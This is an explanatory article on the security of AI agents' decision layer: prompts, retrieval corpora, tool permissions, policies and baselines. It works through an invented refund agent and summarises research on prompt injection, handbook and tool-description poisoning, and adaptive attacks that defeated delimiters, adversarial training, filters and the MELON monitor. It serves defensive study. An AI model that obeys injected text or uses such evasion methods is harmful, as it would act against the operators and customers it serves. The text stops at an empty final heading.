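# Security of the decision layer in AI-mediated systems: prompts, retrieval corpora, tool permissions, agent policies and behavioural baselines

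## How an AI system reaches a decision, and which parts make up the decision layer

In an AI-mediated system, the output of an AI model makes or materially shapes a decision. Examples range from a chatbot that tells a customer whether a return is valid to software that approves payments on its own. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Training fixes the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that governs its output, and most organisations that use a model don't change them. They steer the model through the instructions placed before each request, the documents the system can search, the tools it may operate and the rules on their use. Anyone who can change these can change the system's decisions without altering the weights or the program code. The security of the decision layer deals with who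 can make such changes, what the changes achieve, and how an organisation can prevent or notice them.

A model on its own only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out through a tool and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model proposes the next action. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats this loop as the most basic infrastructure an agent can have.

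### One decision, from request to effect

This section and later ones use an invented refund agent as an example. An online shop uses it to handle customers' refund claims. It may refund up to 200 euros without a human's approval. It consults a returns handbook that the shop's staff maintain, and it has one tool for looking up orders, one for issuing refunds and one for sending emails. It normally approves 60% of claims.

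Suppose a customer writes that a kettle, bought for 80 euros three weeks ago, arrived cracked. Before the model processes this message, the software puts a system prompt in front of it. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer or operator. This one states that the model works for the shop, should follow the handbook, and should refer claims above 200 euros to a colleague. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that such prompts typically come before all other input and may be trusted more.

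The software then fetches material that bears on the claim. It searches the retrieval corpus, the collection of documents it can draw on, which here is the handbook cut into short passages. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual mechanism, called retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever turns the query into a list of numbers, searches an index for the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the model's input. A query about a cracked kettle should bring up the passage on goods damaged in transit, which gives customers 30 days to complain. According to NIST, this method is attractive because an operator can change the information the system uses without retraining the model. The same property makes the handbook worth attacking. Some agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the agent stores in one session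 and reads in later ones. A note might record that this customer prefers store credit.

All of this goes into the context window, along with each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. The context window is the single stream of text, combined from all these sources, that the model reads before it answers. NIST traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

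The model processes that stream and proposes a sensible first step, looking up the order. The software runs the lookup, adds the order record to the stream and calls the model again. The record confirms the price and the date, and the model now proposes a refund of 80 euros. This proposal is structured text, and no money moves until a separate program turns it into a payment.

Before that program acts, a policy check compares the proposal with the shop's rules. It confirms that the order exists, that it belongs to the person asking, and that the amount is within the limit. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such checks, allows the check to approve or refuse the action, modify it, defer it until more information arrives, or require stronger authorisation. A claim for 350 euros should require stronger authorisation.

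The timing of the permission check also matters. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) describes a hypothetical support agent whose permissions the system evaluates only at start-up. Australia's cyber security centre wrote the guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the organisation had plugged in. The agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decisions, and the attacker moves from it to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore call for a policy decision on each action.

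Finally, the tool acts with somebody's authority. A payment system checks the credentials that come with a call but has no access to the reasoning behind it. Errico distinguishes several identities behind a single call, including the human the agent works for, the service account or key it uses, and the agent session. In his example, an assistant queries sales data and emails a report, both times with credentials delegated from the employee who asked. The refund agent's customer, by contrast, has no right to operate the shop's payment system, so the agent has to use the shop's authority to serve a stranger's request.

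### The decision in symbols

A short formula holds the whole path up to the policy check:

y ~ M(s, R(q, C), m, u, T)

The system runs y only if the policy P allows it. M is the model, and y is the action it proposes.

| Symbol | Part | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| s | system prompt | "follow the handbook; pass larger claims to a colleague" |
| C | retrieval corpus | the returns handbook |
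| q | query to the corpus | "item arrived cracked" |
| R(q, C) | passages retrieved from C for q | the rule on goods damaged in transit |
| m | memory | "prefers store credit" |
| u | request | the customer's message |
| T | tool descriptions | look up an order, issue a refund, send an email |
| P | policy | at most 200 euros without approval |

The sign ~ means that the model draws y from a range of possible outputs, some more likely than others, so the agent may approve a claim on one run and refuse the same claim on the next. ASD's ACSC attributes different outputs from apparently identical prompts to chance in the model, variation in the context window and changes in the environment. An attacker who can submit many claims can therefore succeed by raising the probability of a wrongful refund, for example from one in a thousand to one in ten, without controlling the outcome of any single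 claim.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula, in which the model draws an action given the user's prompt, the memory, and the trajectory, which is the list of earlier actions and their results. Its memory includes the system prompt. Here the system prompt s and the memory m are separate because a developer writes s, while the agent itself may write m as it works. The formula above covers a single proposal, but the kettle claim takes at least three (lookup, refund, email), and from the second onwards the input also contains the results of earlier calls. If the order record has a free-text field for delivery notes, text typed by a customer enters the stream that way too, however harmless the original message was.

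It matters that P stands outside the brackets, because writing the shop's 200-euro refund limit into the system prompt would only make larger refunds less likely, whereas a working check in P would stop them. Gertler and colleagues likewise class standing guidance as context visible to the model, and insist that mandatory checks need controls outside the model's discretion. P covers two sorts of rule, for which *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses separate symbols. A permission policy sets which agents may reach which tools and resources, and an information-flow policy sets what the agents may share with one another. In the shop, the refund limit belongs to the permission policy, and a ban on emailing one customer's address to another would belong to the information-flow policy.

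Even a perfect P only limits damage and doesn't ensure that the agent's decisions are right. Suppose the agent would normally approve 600 of 1,000 claims, and someone alters the handbook so that it also approves 100 of the other 400. At 180 euros per claim, the shop loses 18,000 euros, although every payment passes the check. The approval rate rises from 60% to 70%. To detect that change, the shop needs a behavioural baseline, which is a recorded description of how the system normally decides and acts.

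Most measurements of how far a fixed model's surroundings can shift its results come from programming. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% inside one set of surrounding software and 12% inside another. That is about one success against six, and the test did not match the computing effort on the two sides, so the ratio deserves little weight. A stronger comparison in the same paper kept the model and 169 tasks fixed and changed a package of settings around the model; complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. On safety, OpenAI reports that in a preliminary evaluation, its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under the production software and system prompt, compared with a research set-up. Gertler and colleagues caution that this result applies only to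 that evaluation. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single symbol in the formula, but they make it unlikely that the weights alone determine the results.

### What "decision layer" means

The term "decision layer" has no standard definition. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on the accounts and keys that software uses, defines it narrowly as the boundary at which an AI system turns interpreted context into an executable choice, such as calling a tool or declining to act. In the refund example, this boundary lies between the model's proposal and the payment. The group acknowledges that vendors use the term differently, and warns against treating the model's text as the decision itself. In a separate glossary entry, it describes a broader "agent decision plane" that also includes task decomposition and the order of tool calls, and again notes that usage is not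 standardised. *AgentWard* (2026), a proposed security architecture, has a "decision alignment layer" that checks each proposed action against the user's task and the applicable policies before any tool runs.

The nearest established term for the decision layer is "harness". *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model, and dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. The term's meaning is also unsettled. *Harness Engineering* counts safety controls as part of the harness, whereas an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum lists guardrails and harnesses as separate layers and adds that even "AI agent" lacks a settled definition. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, including planning, memory, sandboxing (limits on what a program can access), and the handling of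 retries and timeouts.

Here the decision layer means the changeable parts around a model that determine what it decides and what it may do: instructions, retrieved material, memory, tool permissions, policies and baselines. This is wider than the boundary NHI Management Group draws. A tool permission is the authority to call a given tool, with given arguments, on given resources, in someone's name. Unlike the harness, the decision layer excludes ordinary program code, such as the loop and the retries, and its definition puts more weight on content. For example, whether the handbook allows 30 days or 300 matters more than the fact that the agent has a retriever.

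The wider definition matters in practice because a review confined to the last boundary would find the proposed 80-euro refund within the limit and miss that someone had rewritten the handbook that justified it. A case from early 2026 shows how exposed the earlier parts can be. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the security firm CodeWall's examination of Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform. CodeWall's automated tool exploited a long-familiar kind of database flaw to gain read and write access to the production database, which held Lilli's system prompts. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one database command, without a code change or a new software release. The firm also reported access to 95 model and prompt configurations and to 3.68 million passages of the retrieval corpus.

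Nobody reported that the prompts had been rewritten. CodeWall sells this kind of security testing, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* cites the analyst Edward Kiledjian, who thinks that the vulnerability was probably serious but that CodeWall overstated what it had demonstrated. McKinsey fixed the flaws within a day of hearing about them, and an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone unauthorised had accessed confidential client information. CodeWall said that changing a prompt leaves no log trail, but that is true only if nobody logs writes to the table that holds the prompts. The case is relevant to other systems because the text that governed answers to more than 43,000 employees was stored in an ordinary database alongside the chat messages, and was as easy to alter as they were.

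### Assets, threats and boundaries

Security work begins by identifying what needs protecting. The broadest definition in NIST's glossary entry on *asset* is anything that has value to a person or organisation, and it includes intangible things. The refund agent's obvious assets are the shop's money, the customers' data and the credentials for the payment system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the integrity of the agent's behaviour, meaning that the agent follows its intended policies and goals rather than an attacker's instructions. On that view, the handbook and the system prompt are also assets, even though they have no resale value.

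Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines information security through three properties, which security specialists everywhere use:

- Confidentiality preserves authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. The agent violates it if it emails one customer's address to another.
- Integrity guards against improper modification or destruction of information. An unauthorised edit to the handbook violates it.
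- Availability ensures timely and reliable access. An attacker who traps the agent in endless lookups, so that honest claims wait for days, has attacked availability.

Integrity tends to be the first priority in securing the decision layer, because attackers often reach money or data by changing an instruction or a document.

A threat model describes the attackers a defender expects to face (their goals, knowledge and access) and the parts of the system the defender assumes to be sound. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. An external adversary cannot talk to the agent but can plant material that it may later read. A user-level adversary can write to the agent directly, as any customer of the shop can. An internal adversary can reach components such as the memory or the model itself, which is the most dangerous kind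 of access and the hardest to obtain. A defence that works against a customer may be useless against an employee who can edit the handbook, so a claim that a system is "secure" means little without a stated threat model.

A trust boundary is a place where information or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out two in agents. The first is where outside content, such as web pages and emails, enters the model's context, and they advise treating that content as hostile. The second is between the model's output and the tools, where they regard the model as an untrusted generator of code and say all its output needs validation. They also place the model's weights and the system prompt in the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. This is compatible with distrusting the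 model's output, because tampering with the weights or the prompt would undermine the system, but even an untampered model can propose a harmful action after reading a harmful email.

Prompt injection, a recurring attack at these boundaries, is text from a party without authority that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is direct when the attacker writes to the agent, and indirect when the agent retrieves the text from a document, web page or email. Outside material can contain instructions without being an attack. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe that states an oven temperature, which a cooking assistant told to follow the recipe should obey.

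Poisoning is an unauthorised change to stored material that the model will later read, such as a prompt, a document or a memory. NIST reserves the word for interference with training, but Kim and colleagues apply it to memory, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun to retrieval corpora. Poisoning overlaps with prompt injection when somebody hides an instruction in a stored document, but poisoned text need not contain an instruction. If an intruder changes "30 days" to "300 days" in the returns handbook, a filter that searches for suspicious commands will miss the change, and the model will apply the false rule just as it applied the true one.

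## What it means for a decision to be secure

An item is an asset of the decision layer if someone could change it, without changing code or weights, and thereby alter the system's decisions or their effects.

### The assets

System prompts, retrieval corpora, tool permissions and agent policies clearly pass the test. A behavioural baseline passes because of the words "or their effects". An intruder who raises the recorded normal approval rate from 60% to 70% does not change any refund directly, but the shop stops noticing wrongful refunds and keeps paying them. Logs pass for the same reason, and also because the shop calculates its next baseline from them. Memory passes if a false note such as "claims pre-approved" can affect a later session. Tool descriptions pass too. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a sentence planted in one tool's description leads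 the model to misuse a different, sound tool.

The table applies the test to the refund agent. The owners would differ in another organisation.

| Asset | Owner | Who may rightly change it | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Team that runs the agent | Named developers, after a colleague's review | Integrity |
| Retrieval corpus (the handbook) | Returns department | The handbook's editors | Integrity; also secrecy if some passages are for staff only |
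| Memory | Team that runs the agent | The agent, for the customer it is serving; staff, to correct errors | Integrity, closely followed by secrecy between customers |
| Tool descriptions | Supplier of the tool | The supplier, once the shop accepts the new wording | Integrity |
| Tool permissions | Finance for payments, customer service for emails | Administrators acting for the owner | Integrity |
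| Agent policy | Finance | Finance, never the agent | Integrity, then availability, since refunds must wait while the check is down |
| Behavioural baseline | Fraud team | Fraud analysts | Integrity; also secrecy, since an attacker who knows the alarm level can stay below it |
| Logs | Security team | Nobody; software adds entries and removes them at a fixed age | Integrity, including completeness |

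Integrity comes first in every row partly because the test is about change, so it misses harm done by reading alone. Kim and colleagues put system prompts, agent memory and access keys under confidentiality. Someone who copies the refund agent's prompt alters no decision but learns how to word the next claim. Confidentiality also needs to be protected in a different place. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend limiting each search to what the user may see and filtering the results before they reach the context window, because a user can get a model to ignore an instruction to withhold information.

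The owner column may be the hardest to fill in. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, a common gap is that organisations split their rules across prompts, agents and infrastructure, which makes the authoritative version hard to find. If a figure is 200 euros in the prompt, 250 in the policy check and 500 in the payment system, nobody can tell which of the three is the unauthorised change.

### What the classic three properties miss

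The intruder who changed the handbook's 30 days to 300 committed an ordinary integrity violation. Now suppose that a customer types an instruction into an order's delivery-notes field, which customers are allowed to fill in, and the agent follows it and pays out. Nobody has improperly modified the handbook, the prompt, the permissions or any other stored information, yet the customer has decided the claim. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to describe this kind of failure.

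One answer is that integrity has to cover more than stored data. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, assign risks to each step of a model that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots, who repeatedly observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Prompt injection and faked sensor readings threaten observation. Poisoned training data and manipulated context threaten orientation, and corrupted fine-tuning or misaligned objectives threaten the decision. At the action step, an attacker can manipulate outputs or hijack tool calls, and each call relies on the earlier steps without checking them. Boyd's pilots tried to get inside an opponent's loop by being faster, but an agent's opponent is already inside because the agent has to read material that strangers write.

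Raghavan and Schneier therefore call for integrity of input, processing and output. They also call for "semantic integrity", which would verify the interpretation of data as well as the data itself, but they offer no procedure for it and ask how anyone could checksum a thought. Part of their analysis concerns training, which lies outside the decision layer. The rest applies well to the delivery note, which enters at the observation stage and causes damage at the action stage.

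They also propose a trilemma in which an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. They give no measurements, and the argument is more convincing for some defences than for others. Checking the truth and intent of every delivery note would be slow. A 200-euro limit on refunds only caps the loss, but applying it takes almost no time and needs no judgement about the note.

*AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, adds storage and contextual integrity to input and processing integrity. Adding storage integrity distinguishes the two refund cases, because the altered handbook is a storage failure and the delivery note is an input failure. Contextual integrity means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A smart speaker that turns family conversations into advertising profiles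 violates it even if every word is accurate.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and sorted integrity by what the attacker corrupts:

- Goal integrity means that the agent pursues its authorised objective.
- State and knowledge integrity protects observations, memory and retrieved material from unauthorised modification.
- Action and authorisation integrity keeps actions within delegated authority, including when several tools work in combination.
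- Interaction and trust integrity means that the agent treats information according to its origin and authority.

They add oversight and accountability, and physical safety for agents that act on the physical world. Under this scheme, the altered handbook violates knowledge integrity. The delivery note violates trust integrity first, and authorisation integrity once the money moves. The scheme also covers actions that are each permitted but add up to something nobody authorised, such as four refunds of 150 euros on one 300-euro order, which a per-payment limit would miss. It works well for describing an incident afterwards, but it gives no rule for deciding, while the agent is running, whether a particular goal or instruction is authorised.

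### Who asked, and for what

Contextual security provides such a rule, at least in theory. Kim and colleagues list it as a fourth security goal alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability. It governs which parts of the context may direct the agent and which of those take priority. The idea grew out of contextual integrity, which began as a theory of privacy.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging an action by whether it is authorised rather than by how harmful it looks. For each of the 45 planted tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for prompt injection, one author constructed a situation in which a legitimate user might ask for the same thing. Some of these situations are strained, such as a customer moving 30,000 dollars in instalments below 10,000 to stay under a daily limit, or someone forwarding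 a login code to a trusted partner. A bank would still be right to check such requests. The exercise shows that content alone can't settle whether an action is authorised, but not that content is useless as evidence.

Siu and colleagues would have the system check four things at every step: whether the command came from someone entitled to give it (source authorisation), whether the overall objective is permitted (task alignment), whether the action serves that objective (action alignment), and whether information stays within its boundaries (data isolation). The delivery note fails the first check. Raghavan and Schneier say that a prompt injection is indistinguishable from normal operation. Siu and colleagues agree as far as the wording goes, but they distinguish the two by where the words came from.

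Turning the first question into a formula proved awkward. In their earlier formal framework, Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that orders ingredients and finds, in the text of a recipe website, an instruction to use a particular payment card. They call obedience a violation, because only the user may choose the card, even though the purchase serves the user's task. Their definition says otherwise. It requires four conditions at once, and two of them are:

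- Action alignment: the action serves the task.
- Source authorisation: every source that caused the action is authenticated, or the action serves the task.

The source condition holds whenever the first condition does, so it can never fail on its own, and the card purchase counts as secure. Without the exception, though, the assistant couldn't follow the recipe's oven temperature. The later position paper states source authorisation without the exception, which counts the card purchase as insecure but leaves it unclear whether the assistant may follow the oven temperature. A better repair would attach authority to parts of an action, so that the website could determine the ingredients but only the user could determine the card. The system would then have to track where each argument of a tool call came from.

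### Faithfulness to a purpose, and the people who rely on it

An authorised person can give an agent a command that falls outside the agent's work. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compare an agent's behaviour with the purpose for which an organisation deployed it. They derive that purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. When these conflict, the organisation's policies override the role, and the role overrides the developer's configuration. A lower source may settle what a higher one leaves open, but can't permit what it forbids. For example, a system prompt can't allow refunds on gift cards if company policy rules them out. The system judges the user's wishes against this purpose and doesn't use them to define it.

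A model condenses the three sources into an "intent profile", which covers the agent's mission, tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. An agent preserves intent when

consistent(aₜ, hₜ, profile) = 1 for every step t

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, hₜ is the context at that step, and the value is 1 if the behaviour fits the profile and 0 if it doesn't. A run with even one 0 is a case of "intent drift", but a malicious request that the agent refuses counts only as an attempt.

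To test the idea, Copty and colleagues generated 887 interactions for 35 invented agents and had a model classify each one as legitimate, out of scope, abusive (such as getting a refund agent to write an essay) or malicious. The model's average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 45% when it was given the raw policies and configuration and 79% when it was given the profile instead. The profile added no new authority or rules, so the gain came from how it presented the existing ones. The result may overstate the benefit, because the same model that vetted the test cases also wrote the profiles.

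A second test used 10,536 runs from AgentDojo, where the state of the simulated environment showed whether an attack had succeeded. The profile-based monitor ranked a successful attack as more suspicious than another run 94.9% of the time, against 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, a monitor that compares actions with the user's request. But at a fixed cut-off, about a quarter of the profile-based monitor's alarms were false, against 4% for AlignmentCheck.

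The more serious limit for the decision layer is that Copty and colleagues assume the policies, role descriptions and configuration are authentic. Someone who can rewrite the system prompt can also rewrite the profile, and an agent that obeys the new prompt will still preserve its intent as the new profile defines it. The altered handbook may also go undetected. Their threat model treats retrieved text as untrusted, but a refund after 200 days is consistent with a profile that says "follow the handbook", unless a higher policy states the 30-day limit.

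All of these properties concern what the agent does. A colleague at the shop also decides claims above 200 euros after reading the agent's summary, and a slanted summary could steer that person without any unauthorised tool call. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds two properties to the classic three that are relevant to this risk. Trust means justified confidence in what the system asserts, with traceable sources and independent checks. Autonomy means that people keep their own judgement when they work with the system, so here it refers to the colleague's independence, not the agent's.

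Aydin's evidence supports caution about defences more than it supports the two properties. In 12,180 trials on seven model architectures, prompts that told models to verify information had no measurable effect on planted errors at best, and at worst raised the error rate by 135%. In a separate study with 151 people, a three-minute lesson improved security-relevant decisions by 7.87 percentage points. Neither result shows that trust is a security property, and a model can damage trust without being attacked, for example by inventing a citation.

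### A threshold on influence

Most of these proposals depend on a judgement that is hard to measure, such as whether an action "serves" a task. Wang and colleagues instead define what they call decision-level security by a number. In their leading example, a tool's description says that the agent must read a secret key file before it creates a directory. A user asks for a new directory, and the agent reads the file with a legitimate tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a record of executed calls contains no trace of it. Adapted to the notation used earlier, the definition is:

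I(x, y) ≤ θ for every x in F(y)

- y is the proposed tool call, made up of the tool's name and its arguments.
- x is one source in the context, such as the user's request or a tool's description.
- I(x, y) is the influence of that source on the call, a number that is never negative.
- F(y) is the set of sources that must not shape this call.
- θ (theta) is the largest influence the defender will tolerate.

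For an email, a policy might require the recipient's address to come from the user. Every tool description then belongs to F(y). If one of them strongly influenced the address, the call is insecure, whatever the address is.

Whether a decision counts as secure depends on how one measures influence. Wang and colleagues say that current knowledge of language models doesn't allow a theoretical definition of influence, so they use attention as a stand-in. Attention is the set of weights with which a model draws on earlier pieces of text as it produces each new one. Their program, MindGuard, discards words that attract attention regardless of meaning, then squares the remaining weights between a source and the tool call and adds them up. It divides the total for each tool the agent did not call by the combined total for the user's request and the tool it did call. A high ratio raises an alarm.

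A lower alarm threshold catches more poisoned calls but raises more false alarms. With one small model, Qwen3-8b, a threshold of 0.3 caught all 68 poisoned calls but also flagged 38.9% of the normal calls made while a poisoned description was present. At 0.9, false alarms fell to 0.9%, but the program missed six of the 68 poisoned calls. These are good results against attackers who weren't trying to evade detection. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is "not strictly causal" and that their argument that the method resists evasion is heuristic. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

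A more direct measure of a source's influence would compare the model's calls with and without that source. Kim and colleagues describe defences of this kind. The repeated runs cost money, and because the model's output varies by chance, one changed answer is weak evidence of influence. If two poisoned descriptions each contain a request for the same file, removing only one leaves the calls unchanged, so neither appears to have any influence. A small influence can also have a large effect when a claim is borderline, by turning a refusal into a payment.

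Someone also has to specify F(y). In the definition's first version, it contains the malicious tools, which the defender usually can't identify. In the second, a policy names the permitted and forbidden sources for each call, so the quality of the definition depends on that policy. MindGuard's automatic alarm assumes by default that only the user's request and the called tool's own description should influence a call. That would be too strict for a shop whose order-lookup tool carries the legitimate note "use before any refund". It would also be too lenient, because MindGuard assumes an honest user, and the refund agent's user is a stranger seeking money.

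The definition does not cover errors in a permitted source. The handbook is supposed to influence refunds strongly. If it lists 300 days instead of 30, no forbidden source will exceed the threshold, and the call will count as secure. This is true whether an intruder changed the number or an editor mistyped it.

A usable standard for the refund agent therefore requires that everyone who changed an asset in the table was entitled to do so, and that no source shaped a part of the action it had no authority over. The altered handbook fails the first condition and the delivery note fails the second. The tired editor's mistake passes both, as it should, because the editor had the right to change that page.

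### Wrong decisions and insecure ones

The editor's mistake still costs the shop money, but the system applied an incorrect decision rule as written, and proofreading is a better remedy than access control. Schneier and Ottenheimer, however, count some pure accidents as integrity failures, including NASA's loss of a Mars probe because two programs used different units. Cases with no attacker matter when defining where the decision layer ends, but they call for a different response from tampering.

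Tampered decisions can also be right. Suppose an agent normally judges all 1,000 claims in the earlier example correctly, approving the 600 that deserve it. After someone alters the handbook, it also approves 100 that it should refuse, but it still gets 900 right. An untampered agent that misreads dates and gets 120 claims wrong is right on only 880. The second agent is less accurate but more secure, because no outsider chooses which claims it gets wrong.

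Tests that measure only outcomes blur this distinction. Siu and colleagues point out that some agents in WASP appeared safe because they lacked the skill to finish the planted task. These agents had still accepted an instruction from an untrusted source, which the position paper already counts as the security failure, and a more capable model might carry it out. Copty and colleagues' AgentDojo experiment has a related gap. They define one inconsistent step as drift, but they counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's whole objective. They put all 7,959 failed attacks in the harmless group, including any in which the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions but could not finish.

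The distinction also determines how many claims the returns department has to review. If it finds its own typing error, it can search for refunds issued after day 30 and review those. But if it finds that an intruder had write access to the handbook, it doesn't know what else the agent read during that time, so it has to re-examine every claim from the period, including the 600 that it will approve again.

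## How well models separate instructions from data

The delivery note in the refund example works as an attack only if the model treats a customer's text as an instruction from the shop. Attacks through web pages, emails, tool descriptions and stored memories usually depend on the same mistake, and so do many attempts to extract secrets from a prompt.

The software labels parts of the context window as "system", "user" or "tool" to tell the model where text comes from. But the model receives the labels and the text between them as a single sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that it reads and produces. Training makes the model more likely to obey text under a system label than text under a tool label, but nothing in the model's architecture stops a tool's text from having the same effect. The model has to infer which text has authority from labels, wording and position.

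### What databases and processors can do

SQL injection, an older attack on websites, exploits a similar confusion. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A vulnerable website builds a command by pasting in the name that a customer typed. If the "name" contains SQL, the database runs that too. Prepared statements, or parameterised queries, remove the problem. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it only as a value, whatever it contains.

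Processors have a comparable protection against attackers who insert program code into memory meant for data. The operating system sets a no-execute bit on that memory, and the processor will not run anything stored there. Neither mechanism has to recognise an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security firms, uses both examples to show the kind of protection that agents lack.

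In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. He says the two look alike because both can turn data into instructions. For example, a recruiter's model that scores CVs may read hidden text in one of them telling it to approve the candidate. But a database handles instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so its defences try to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't make.

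David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he thinks they can't fix it in a language model. He therefore advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is too great.

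The point about tokens shows that there is no guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data, but it doesn't show how often models fail. A shop could accept one failure in a billion claims, and we need measurements to find out whether training and filters can get close to that rate.

### Four defences and an attacker who adapts

Many evaluations test a defence against a fixed list of known attack texts, which overstates the strength of any defence designed with similar texts in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes how the defended system responds and adjusts. For agents, they mainly used an automated search in which one model writes candidate texts, the defended agent reads them, and a critic model scores each result from 1 to 10. The first model then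 receives a selection of earlier attempts to improve. The search had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo test suite, so a success rate of 90% means that at least one try worked in 90% of the scenarios.

The simplest defence uses delimiters, which mark where trusted material ends and outside material begins. Spotlighting adds these markers and tells the model what they mean. It made almost no difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search succeeded in 99% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 100% without it, and the median successful search took 14 tries instead of 13. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%, although single searches vary a lot and more of them might have closed the gap. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside material, left the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro at 95%. One successful text presented the attacker's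 task as a step required by the user's own task, and repeating the user's request does little to counter such a text.

Training can go further than markers. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's system message above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. They trained it to follow lower-ranked instructions that fitted the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflicted. A refund agent trained this way should disregard an order to pay that arrives in a delivery note, because the note is tool output. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, recount that in 2025 an attacker model trained by trial and error got its instructions past GPT-5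 and Gemini 2.5, despite the hierarchies built into such models.

Adversarial training adds examples of attacks to the training material so that the model learns to ignore them. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way. A fixed attack template succeeded in 35% of scenarios against the original model and 5% against MetaSecAlign. A search attack run by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 100% of scenarios against the original and 96% against MetaSecAlign, but the median successful search took 37 tries instead of 14. Against StruQ, another model trained to keep instructions and data apart, an attacker that imitated a system prompt succeeded in every case tested.

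They draw a lesson from image recognition, where adversarial training gave real protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as the model learned. Kurakin and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a project that applies a similar idea to prompt injection by having an attacker model and a defender play against each other.

Classifiers screen the main model's input without changing the model itself. Typically a smaller model, trained on harmless texts and known attacks, flags suspicious documents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind three such filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor), the search for a successful attack still succeeded in 90% to 94% of scenarios. PIGuard reduced this to 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, against 74% without a filter. One text that got past a filter presented the deletion of a file as a company's routine record-keeping,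 so little in it looked suspicious. The attacker also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, which an outsider attacking a real system would rarely get.

Filters can still stop many attacks. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards in its browser agent cut an internal test attacker's success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker combined techniques already known to work, so new ones might succeed more often.

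In tests of a defence called MELON, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had details of its design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material it has read. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the material, not the user. Without details of this method, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues supplied the details, the search soon found texts that triggered the attacker's tool call in the normal run but not in the summary run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

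In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one human attacker succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours people because many of them attacked each scenario independently, while the search had only one run.

### Results for newer models

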